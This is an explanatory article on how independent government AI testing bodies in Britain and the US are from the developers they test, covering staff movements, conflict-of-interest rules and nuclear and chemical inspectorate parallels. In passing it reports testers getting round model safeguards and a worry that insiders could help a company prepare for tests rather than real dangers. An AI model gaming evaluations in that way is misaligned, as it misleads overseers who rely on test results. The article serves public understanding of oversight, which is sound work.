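# Independence of government AI testers from the developers they evaluate

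## Government AI testers and what independence means

Government AI testers are public bodies that examine AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their defences, often before release. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both test models from a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither has a legal right to see a model, so they can test only with the developers' permission. Several of their senior scientists also used to work for those developers. For both reasons, people ask how freely the testers can judge what they find.

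### The testers

The British body, the older one, began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and made into a permanent AI Safety Institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it the jobs of testing advanced models, doing safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Kyle announced its present name in February 2025 in *Remarks made by technology secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the department that had housed the institute and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government.

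CAISSI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its current name, which includes the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, it is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. The director is also CAISSI's acting head, because it has had no permanent head since the resignation reported in July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

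Neither government has written its tester's role into law. British ministers once committed to putting UK AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's rules. The report also stresses that UK AISI is not a regulator. Some people want to keep it that way to protect its independence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory powers would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body, presumably because developers would share less with an office that could punish them. Parliament could largely satisfy both positions by requiring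 developers to give UK AISI access and leaving penalties to another body.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a provider that refuses.

Published budget figures for the two voluntary testers, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives CAISI about $15 million for 2026 and the British institute almost six times as much. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's yearly allocation, while Transformer, a publication on AI policy, adds half of a $10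 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI draws over two years. Both ratios are probably based on the £66 million per financial year that the AI Security Institute gives on its website. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, or 8.6 times the smaller CAISI figure and 5.7 times the larger.

Staff numbers are rougher. The British technical team had just over 30 researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put it at more than a hundred technical experts. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has over three times CAISSI's staff. If that estimate counts the same kinds of staff at both, CAISSI has about thirty people across six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026. The British government has since announced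 more money. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions another £500 million in the Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, with no separate figure for testing.

Funding affects independence because a tester with few engineers and little computing power has to borrow more from the developer. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. This may reflect the funding gap, since a shortage of staff would explain it, but so would an agreement that kept American findings out of such documents.

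### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of a model before its public release. The 2023 founding paper described how the British government meant such tests to work, and later statements from ministers and from NIST show which parts of that plan were put into practice. Developers have more control over whether a test happens and what follows from the result than over the testing itself.

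1. The two sides make an agreement. In 2023 leading AI companies pledged priority access to the British taskforce, and the government then sought the same for the institute. CAISSI signs voluntary access agreements with developers, and one of its six teams manages them. The developer chooses whether to sign and can bargain over every term.

2. The developer gives access to the model. It picks the date and the version, and it decides whether the testers may only send the model questions or may also look at how the company built it. The date alone can settle how much the test is worth, because a model that arrives a week before launch gets a week of testing. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI already received recent frontier models before release.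 The Commons committee's answer, four months later, was that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it.

3. The tester examines the model. The founding paper named four areas: abilities that would help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of the model's own protections, and loss of human control. Methods run from automated attacks on the whole system to close study of a single protective component. CAISSI concentrates on risks it can demonstrate in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Here the tester chooses the questions, and it has one real advantage over the developer, since some national-security tests depend on secret knowledge that only governments hold. The developer still matters if the testers need its engineers to make the model run properly.

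4. The tester reports back to the developer. Giving companies feedback on their models is among the tasks that Transformer lists for CAISSI, and UK AISI describes its close work with companies as a way to support their decisions on safety. The developer hears the findings before the public does, and can dispute them.

5. The developer decides what to change. Narayan, whom Computer Weekly quoted on the British approach, spoke of working directly with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. The fixing is the company's business, though. The founding paper ruled out any verdict that a system is "safe" and any responsibility for release decisions. The government expected companies to act where it identified a risk, but had no means of making them.

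6. Somebody may publish the results. Sometimes the tester writes a report. Sometimes the findings appear only in the developer's system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks that a company issues at release, and then the company holds the pen. The British government promised in 2023 to share results "as appropriate", which leaves room for a good deal of silence, and the Trump administration halted CAISSI's model reports in June 2026.

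### Independence in fact and in appearance

A tester is independent if it can choose, carry out and report a test without influence from anyone with a stake in the result. Financial auditors, who also judge the people they work with, distinguish two kinds of independence, and the distinction applies well to AI testers. A tester is independent in fact if it bases its conclusion on the evidence alone. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider who knew of its ties would see no strong reason to doubt the conclusion.

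An evaluator's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. An evaluator who left a developer last year may judge its new model fairly and still look compromised. Another with no visible ties may soften a finding because access to the next model depends on the developer's goodwill. The second case does more damage and is much harder to detect. Since nobody can inspect an evaluator's motives, rules on independence mostly address appearances, by forbidding ties that would worry an outsider or requiring their disclosure. A conflict of interest, in this sense, is a private stake or loyalty that could affect an official's judgement, whether or not it does.

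A British dispute in September 2026 was about possible rather than proven influence. Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep his post at the agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She named no decision that had favoured Anthropic. She asked how the government would secure confidence in the agency's independence, and whether some conflicts are too serious to be handled by recusal (standing aside from particular decisions). ARIA does not test models, so the case does not directly concern UK AISI, but the same argument would apply to the chair of a testing body.

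### Independence from whom

When the British government founded its institute, it promised evaluations independent of commercial pressures. That promise covers pressure from developers but not from the tester's own government, which also has a stake in the result and may want a thriving AI industry, a diplomatic success or an embarrassed rival.

Ministers influence what the testers study. The 2023 plan for the British institute included biased outputs and discrimination. In the speech that renamed the institute, Kyle said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. So a politician changed the institute's list of subjects in the same speech in which he praised its distance from politics. The change may have been sensible, and the institute still studies how AI could influence people, but its scientists did not make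 the decision alone.

The American mandate goes further. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that serves as industry's main contact in the government and also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The second duty gives CAISSI some reason to prefer reassuring results about American models, though nothing in the mandate shows that it acts on that reason. Even so, the duty alone weakens CAISSI's appearance of independence. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISSI out of the Commerce Department because that department's mission is economic growth.

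In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later the Associated Press (AP), citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that findings might be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

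Critics fear that a developer that cannot pressure the tester can pressure the tester's superiors, which connects the two kinds of independence. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 shows how that might happen. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department's decision to restrict the models came out of a contest among presidential advisers and several business leaders, and CAISI, which seems to have tested the model days before, had little influence on it. This suggests that a company with something to lose would have done better to lobby the White House than to argue with the evaluators, though it is not evidence that anyone interfered with the test. A government can also be hostile to one developer, and then the tester needs protection from pressure to find fault.

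In Britain, the tester has a similar but looser tie to the centre of government. UK AISI briefs the prime minister directly, and the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The taskforce exists partly to unlock AI's benefits for growth. Someone in both roles can take test results to decision-makers, which is the purpose of having a tester, but also regularly hears what results they hope for.

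### Four channels of influence

A developer can influence a tester in four ways. The first is through people, because evaluators come from developers, may return to them, and keep friends and sometimes financial interests there. Leung, for example, used to lead a team at OpenAI. The second is through tools, because the tester needs the developer's model and sometimes its engineers and computers, and whoever supplies the equipment can affect the results. UK AISI is better placed than most because it has its own open-source testing software, Inspect, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, but it cannot build the model it tests. The third is through the terms of cooperation, which set what the tester may examine, how long it has and what it may publish. The fourth is through the developer's power to refuse to cooperate. Even if the developer never refuses, an evaluator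 who knows that the next agreement is voluntary has a reason to be agreeable during this one.

Two international inspectorates have dealt with the same channels for decades, under treaties that oblige member states to let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, measure the material there and compare it with the state's records. Every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these checks. The agency calls them safeguards, a word AI developers use for measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the equivalent work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles, the last of them in July 2023,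 and still visit industrial plants that handle chemicals with a possible military use. In both systems the duty falls on the state, which must ensure that companies on its territory admit the inspectors. A state may object to a particular inspector but not to inspection itself. UK AISI and CAISSI have no comparable treaty or statute, so a developer can legally refuse them access.

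## Staff who move between developers and government testers

An evaluator can be tied to a developer by a staff loan, a visiting position, or a past or future job there. These arrangements differ in who pays the evaluator during the tests and where the evaluator expects to work next, so a rule that works for one may have no effect on another.

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed time, often paying their salary throughout. If OpenAI lent an engineer to UK AISI for a year, the engineer would test models, perhaps OpenAI's own, while expecting to return to OpenAI. The IAEA has long borrowed experts from governments on similar terms. A guest researcher post at NIST is close to a secondment. The guest works there under an agreement without becoming a federal employee, and usually stays on the payroll of a home institution. A permanent recruit has resigned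 from the developer and works only for the government. When an official leaves government for a developer, critics worry that the official may already have wanted the job in the months before the move, and that the developer now employs someone who knows how the tests work.

### Loans of staff

There is no documented case of a developer lending an employee to UK AISI or CAISI. But neither body appears to have published a list of staff on loan, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

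Shone (2026) reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that organisations including the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and Faculty, a British AI company, had lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed UK AISI. None of these three builds the models that UK AISI tests. The Blair Institute hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then sent that person straight back to the same job on loan. Another Blair Institute employee wrote that he had played a key part in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan during an 11-month secondment.

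A developer could have lent staff to the department through the DSIT Fellowship. techUK's *DSIT opportunities*, a notice from the technology industry's trade association, advertised 25 part-time, 12-month secondments under the scheme. Meta has come closest to placing people in government, though it provided money rather than staff. According to Dunton (2026), in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*, the company gave $1 million to fund a cohort of "AI fellows" for a year through the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. The fellows build software for public services and do not test models.

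In 2025 several British public bodies received a freedom-of-information request for the number of staff on loan from technology and AI companies since 5 July 2024, the day the Labour government took office. The National Archives' *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies* records that the archives had none. The data-protection regulator, the ICO (2025), and the fraud prosecutor, the SFO, replied that they did not hold the information. The statistics office, ONS, listed three secondees in answer to a similar request, one of them on a two-year loan from the Ellison Institute. Answers from DSIT and UK AISI would settle the question for AI testing, but neither seems to have published one.

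In the US, a developer that wanted to lend staff to government testers would probably have to use a guest researcher arrangement. The main federal scheme for borrowing outside staff, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, but not companies. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) describes a call for experts that offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It mentions no rule on whether a guest may come from a developer.

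### How a tie could bend a judgement

A tie to a developer could influence evaluators' judgments without anyone falsifying a result. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a UK AISI team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Evaluators then have to decide whether six hours of expert work means the safeguards are weak or fairly strong, how prominently to report the finding, and whether to keep attacking for another day.

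An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can gain from a favorable report on that company or a harsh report on a rival. Stepping aside only from tests of that company would therefore leave the evaluator with a conflict of interest when testing rivals. Selling the shares removes both conflicts, at a cost to the owner.

The hope of a future job is harder to remove. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some called the work a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave eventually. The developers they test are the obvious next employers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company might go easy on it, but might also try to impress it by finding a flaw its own engineers missed.

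Testers who used to work for a developer can remain loyal to it even without a financial tie. When a test gives an odd result, they may accept an old colleague's explanation more readily than a stranger would. Those who left on bad terms may accept it less readily.

The least specific worry is that testers and developers share an outlook. People who learned their trade at the same few companies may agree on which dangers to test for and how much protection is enough, and then they will tend to overlook the same things. A critic made a similar complaint in a comment on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Paul Christiano's explanation of a move discussed below. The critic argued that AI companies have heavily captured the field of AI safety, and that anyone who joins OpenAI gives up some freedom to speak plainly about it. Selling shares or observing a waiting period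 would not change a shared outlook, but recruiting evaluators from elsewhere might. UK AISI does some of this. Its roughly 100 staff include people from universities and the intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

### Recruits and investors at the testers

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that became UK AISI. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the terms he agreed with the department's most senior official. Four of his investments fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, whatever they were worth when sold, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability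 AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which the department did not consider in scope.

Without the fixed price, Hogarth could have kept any rise in value between his appointment and the sale, when he was already influencing policy. The rule was expensive for him, as The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and at a possible $900 billion in May 2026. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that the decision was not trivial.

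Hogarth is still a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and has agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, except for pooled funds in which he is only a passive minority investor. He also promised to stay out of government purchases involving companies he had a stake in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests.

UK AISI hired several of its senior staff from developers through ordinary recruitment. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become the institute's chief technology officer (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute had hired other well-known researchers from the same two companies.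 These people resigned from their old jobs, and nothing on the public record suggests that any of them has a right to return.

Hogarth's declaration is public because he holds a public appointment. British civil servants must also declare shareholdings that could benefit from their official position, but to their department, and must follow instructions about keeping or selling them. UK AISI does not appear to have published such declarations for the researchers who run its tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them still holds shares in a former employer.

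Test findings count against crude favouritism towards developers by these recruits. The New York Times says the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. TIME describes joint British and American tests in which evaluators could "routinely" get round the protections built into a version of Claude. These findings don't rule out a milder favouritism, in which evaluators find a gap but describe it gently. Detecting that would require comparing how evaluators with and without ties to developers judged the same model, and no such comparison seems to exist.

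The American case that drew the most attention was that of Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISSI, then still called CAISI, but he barely started the job. There are two accounts of what followed.

Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives the department's account. The department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was going through the joining process. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a blunter account from The Washington Post, based on anonymous sources, in which Burns began work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that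 Thursday. According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

The accounts conflict on whether Burns ever started the job. The reasons they give could both be true, since the department might have moved in a different direction on White House orders. According to a note on Mitchell's article, an earlier version said Burns "would leave CAISI", which fits slightly better with his having started.

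If the Post is right, Burns's removal is weak evidence that officials feared lenient testing. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials therefore had a political reason to distrust someone from Anthropic, however he might have tested its models. Officials can use a tie to a developer as a pretext as well as a ground for concern, and published rules would make it easier to tell which it was. Fall left after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

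### From the testers to the developers

Christiano led alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. On 16 April 2024 the commerce secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

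Reports differed on whether Christiano had left the government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrote that he "served" as an adviser to CAISSI. Financial News (2026) said that he had left CAISSI but was still a senior technical adviser at a government safety office under the Commerce Department, a description that fits CAISSI itself. The most direct source, the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, describes him in the present tense as a senior adviser at CAISSI. A footnote adds that in this role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That promise only makes sense if he still had a government job, so he had not left government when he joined the board. No later departure seems to be on record.

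The recusal is broad, and it needs to be, because an evaluation of an Anthropic or Google model can help or hurt OpenAI almost as much as a test of OpenAI's own. But evaluating models was a large part of Christiano's work at CAISSI, so the government keeps an adviser who can no longer advise on CAISSI's central task. Recusal also doesn't address what he already knows. He sits on a committee that oversees safety at a company whose models CAISSI tests, and he has worked on those tests. That knowledge might make the committee a better overseer, but it might also help the company prepare for the tests rather than for the dangers they are meant to detect.

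Christiano gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He warned that AI could permanently escape human control, and put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. He also said that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He did not discuss his government post. The statement does not read as an attempt to please OpenAI, but his frankness in his first week on the board is a poor guide to how frank he will be in his second year.

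Matt Clifford's case reached Parliament. The dispute was over ARIA, but he has also served on UK AISI's advisory board. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists him as a member of that board from 3 November 2023, and ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as its vice chair on 9 January 2026. He was also the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities from January 2025.

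Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September 2026. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* gives his title as managing director of international affairs, responsible for the company's dealings with governments outside North America. It is unclear whether he still had his seat at UK AISI by then. The Cabinet Office has since made Leung the institute's vice-chair, so Clifford had probably given up that title, but no published document gives the date of his departure from the advisory board or any conditions attached to it.

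The government's handling of the ARIA post is much better documented. The science minister, Chris McDonald, wrote to the Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and would not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. On 6 September, four days after the announcement of his new job, he decided to resign, saying that he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work.

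McDonald let him stay as interim chair until 6 November under stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. In his letter, McDonald did not give a general answer to Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal, but the ban on partnerships amounts to a partial answer because it restricted the whole agency as well as its chair. McDonald also asked his officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures.

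Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. According to The Next Web, ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, and Anthropic says he had no part in or sight of the discussions about it. Critics worry more about what he knows. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. An evaluator who joined a developer knowing which attacks a government tester had not yet tried could weaken the government's position in the same way.

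### The written rules

American law is strictest about financial conflicts of interest. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute, bars federal officials from taking a substantial personal part in a particular matter that affects their financial interests. These include the interests of a spouse or minor child, and of any organisation where the official is a director or employee or is negotiating for a job. An evaluator who opened job talks with Google would therefore have to stop testing Gemini. Christiano's recusal fits the same provision because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in the company. An agency can waive the ban if it finds the interest too small to affect the official's work.

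A federal ethics regulation, unlike Section 208, covers loyalty to a former employer, for one year. During that year, an official should not work on a matter in which the old employer is a party if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. Burns, who came directly from Anthropic, would have needed either that permission or someone else to handle Anthropic's agreements and tests. This would have been awkward for the head of a body that deals with only a few developers, at a time when Anthropic's Mythos model was causing alarm about hacking.

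Section 207 of the same title governs what officials do after they leave government. It permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter they worked on, and it bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency on any matter for a year. It does not stop them from working for a developer. A former CAISSI evaluator could immediately join OpenAI and help its engineers prepare for the next CAISSI test, as long as a colleague handled contact with CAISSI. Other laws forbid passing on classified material or a rival's trade secrets, but not general knowledge of how the testers work.

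All of this applies to federal officers and employees. A guest researcher who is neither would probably fall outside Section 208, leaving the guest's agreement with NIST as the only protection. The guest arrangement, which is the most like a loan from a developer, therefore has the weakest legal protection.

In Britain, much depends on individual letters of appointment. Clifford's terms as AI adviser, which DSIT published, barred new investments in AI companies, required him to stand aside from public procurement decisions, and required the department's agreement before he took another job during his appointment. For ten weeks after it ended, he could not give investment advice to his venture firm, but the terms did not limit which company he could join later. The department also stated in the terms that it did not expect his UK AISI role to conflict with the adviser's post.

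Britain's general rules on later jobs, the Business Appointment Rules, require senior civil servants to ask permission for new jobs for up to two years after they leave. More junior ones must ask for a year if, for example, they had official dealings with the new employer, a condition that an evaluator who had tested a developer's model would surely meet. The government can ask for a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The rules have no statutory force, and for most staff the department they are leaving makes the decision. A version of the rules for ministers covered Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created UK AISI. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) is a letter advising him on his paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic.

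The government has since abolished that advisory committee and divided its work between other watchdogs. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling asks for a statutory cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies their policies affect. For testers, this would close the gap Section 207 leaves open in America, but it would also make government jobs less attractive to people who can earn many times more elsewhere.

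The EU has the most explicit test of independence. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel's experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests. Article 92 applies the same criteria to outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. Article 68 itself sets no period after which a former employee counts as independent, so it is unclear whether someone like Irving would qualify. Separate rules require the Commission's own staff to report new jobs for two years after they leave.

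### Whether insiders are worth the risk

The argument for hiring from developers is that few other people have the relevant experience. According to TIME, only the AI companies could do safety tests of this kind before UK AISI existed. Irving told the magazine that some experiments could still be done only inside those companies, at least with the access the institute had then. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does, were studied mostly inside the companies. A government that refused to hire former employees in order to look more independent would have fewer staff who know where a model is likely to fail, and would depend more on the developer to tell it.

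In other fields, economists have measured whether people who move between an industry and its overseers become lenient. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and some later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC. If those who left had been seeking favour, their cases should have ended more mildly. The researchers measured outcomes such as the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant.

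On the whole, the lawyers who went on to defence firms had been tougher. The most likely explanation is that such firms pay for a good record in hard cases. But the researchers found some sign of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

That is encouraging for AI testers only if their position is similar, and it differs in one respect. The SEC's lawyers moved to firms that defend accused companies, whereas an evaluator who leaves UK AISI for OpenAI joins the company whose models the institute was testing. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied US patent examiners who, like that evaluator, went to work for firms their office had dealt with. It found that they had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*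 (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found the same pattern among credit analysts, who gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other firms they rated. Credit analysts work for private agencies, but like AI evaluators they judge companies that may want to hire them.

The evidence is therefore mixed, probably because the jobs give ambitious staff different ways to impress a future employer. Attacking a model's defences is like arguing a case at trial, because success is visible. Developers want people who are good at it, so an evaluator hoping for a job has a strong reason to break in. Deciding whether a finding is serious, or how to word it for the public, is more like granting a patent or assigning a rating, because leniency is easy to hide and pleases the company. If that is right, conflict-of-interest rules matter most for the people who interpret and write up the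 results, who are usually more senior, and less for former employees on the attacking team.

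## How the nuclear and chemical inspectorates choose and bind their staff

The IAEA and the OPCW have a staffing problem similar to that of government AI testers. They inspect states, but every inspector is a citizen of some state, and many learned the work in that state's laboratories, plants or armed forces. Governments foresaw this and wrote staff rules into the founding treaties, so the head of an inspectorate cannot waive them. Annexes and staff regulations add the detail.

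### Instructions and recruitment

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, forbids the director general and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the agency. Member states promise not to try to influence any of them. The ban covers instructions from reactor companies as well as from governments. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) repeat the ban and require recruits to swear or affirm that they will act only in the agency's interests. Recruits may keep their national feelings, political views and religion, and they may vote, but they may not otherwise take part in politics.

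Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same ban on OPCW staff taking instructions from governments. Inspectors work under the director-general, and all staff are responsible only to the Conference, where every member state has a seat, and the Executive Council, which has 41 members. A government that dislikes an inspector's findings can complain to either body, where other governments also vote, but it cannot give the inspector orders.

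States may not instruct an inspectorate, but they can still try to change its leadership, so the person at the top is less protected. The United States accused José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, of mismanagement, and in April 2002 it persuaded the Conference to dismiss him with about three years of his term left. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said that Washington really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have given OPCW inspectors a role there. In 2003 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff complaints against the OPCW, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back.

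The ban on government instructions has no direct equivalent at UK AISI or its American counterpart, whose staff are officials and take instructions from their own government. The closest rule they could adopt is a ban on instructions from developers, which would probably change little because nobody has suggested that developers give evaluators orders.

Both treaties put efficiency, competence and integrity first in hiring. The director must then pay "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Recruiting widely makes it harder for one government to fill the inspectorate with its own people and gives the director enough nationalities to build mixed teams.

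Unlike the Convention, the IAEA's Statute also makes each member's contribution to the agency a consideration in hiring. In practice this conflicts with the aim of recruiting from many countries. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), the agency had 1,136 regular professional staff on 1 June 2025, from 108 of its 180 member states. A third of them came from Western Europe. France had 69, China 39, Iran seven and Israel one. These figures cover all regular professional staff and don't show how many inspectors came from each country. The agency measures shortfalls against each region's share of the budget, and by that measure it had 52 too few people from the Far East and 31 too few from North America.

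The OPCW may employ only citizens of states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and so agreed to accept inspections. This excludes Egyptians, Israelis, North Koreans and South Sudanese unless they are also citizens of a member state.

### Inspecting one's own country

Neither the IAEA's Statute and staff regulations nor the Chemical Weapons Convention bars inspectors from routine inspections in their own country. Part II of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the OPCW to send every member state the names, nationalities, ranks and professional backgrounds of its proposed inspectors. Germany would therefore receive a German inspector's name and could accept that inspector like any other. The director of either body may still choose to avoid such assignments as a matter of good management, and has an obvious reason to.

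The omission is more reasonable than it looks. In a routine inspection, the team compares a site's declared figures with what it finds, which leaves limited room for favouritism. A normal team has two to four people, all full-time OPCW staff, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms. A British inspector who wanted to overlook something at a British plant would usually have to get it past a colleague from another country.

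Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that accuses another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW then sends a team at very short notice to a place the requesting state names, whether or not the inspected state ever declared it. Under Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, the director-general picks the team from inspectors specially designated for this work, and it may not include nationals of either state. The requesting state can name an observer to accompany the team, but that person is not an inspector.

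The rule excludes nationals of both the inspected state and the requesting state. An inspector from the inspected state might want to find nothing, and one from the requesting state might want to confirm their government's allegation. AI testing has the same conflict of interest on both sides. An equivalent rule for a disputed test would exclude former employees of the developer under test and of its main competitors, which could remove much of the senior staff at today's testers.

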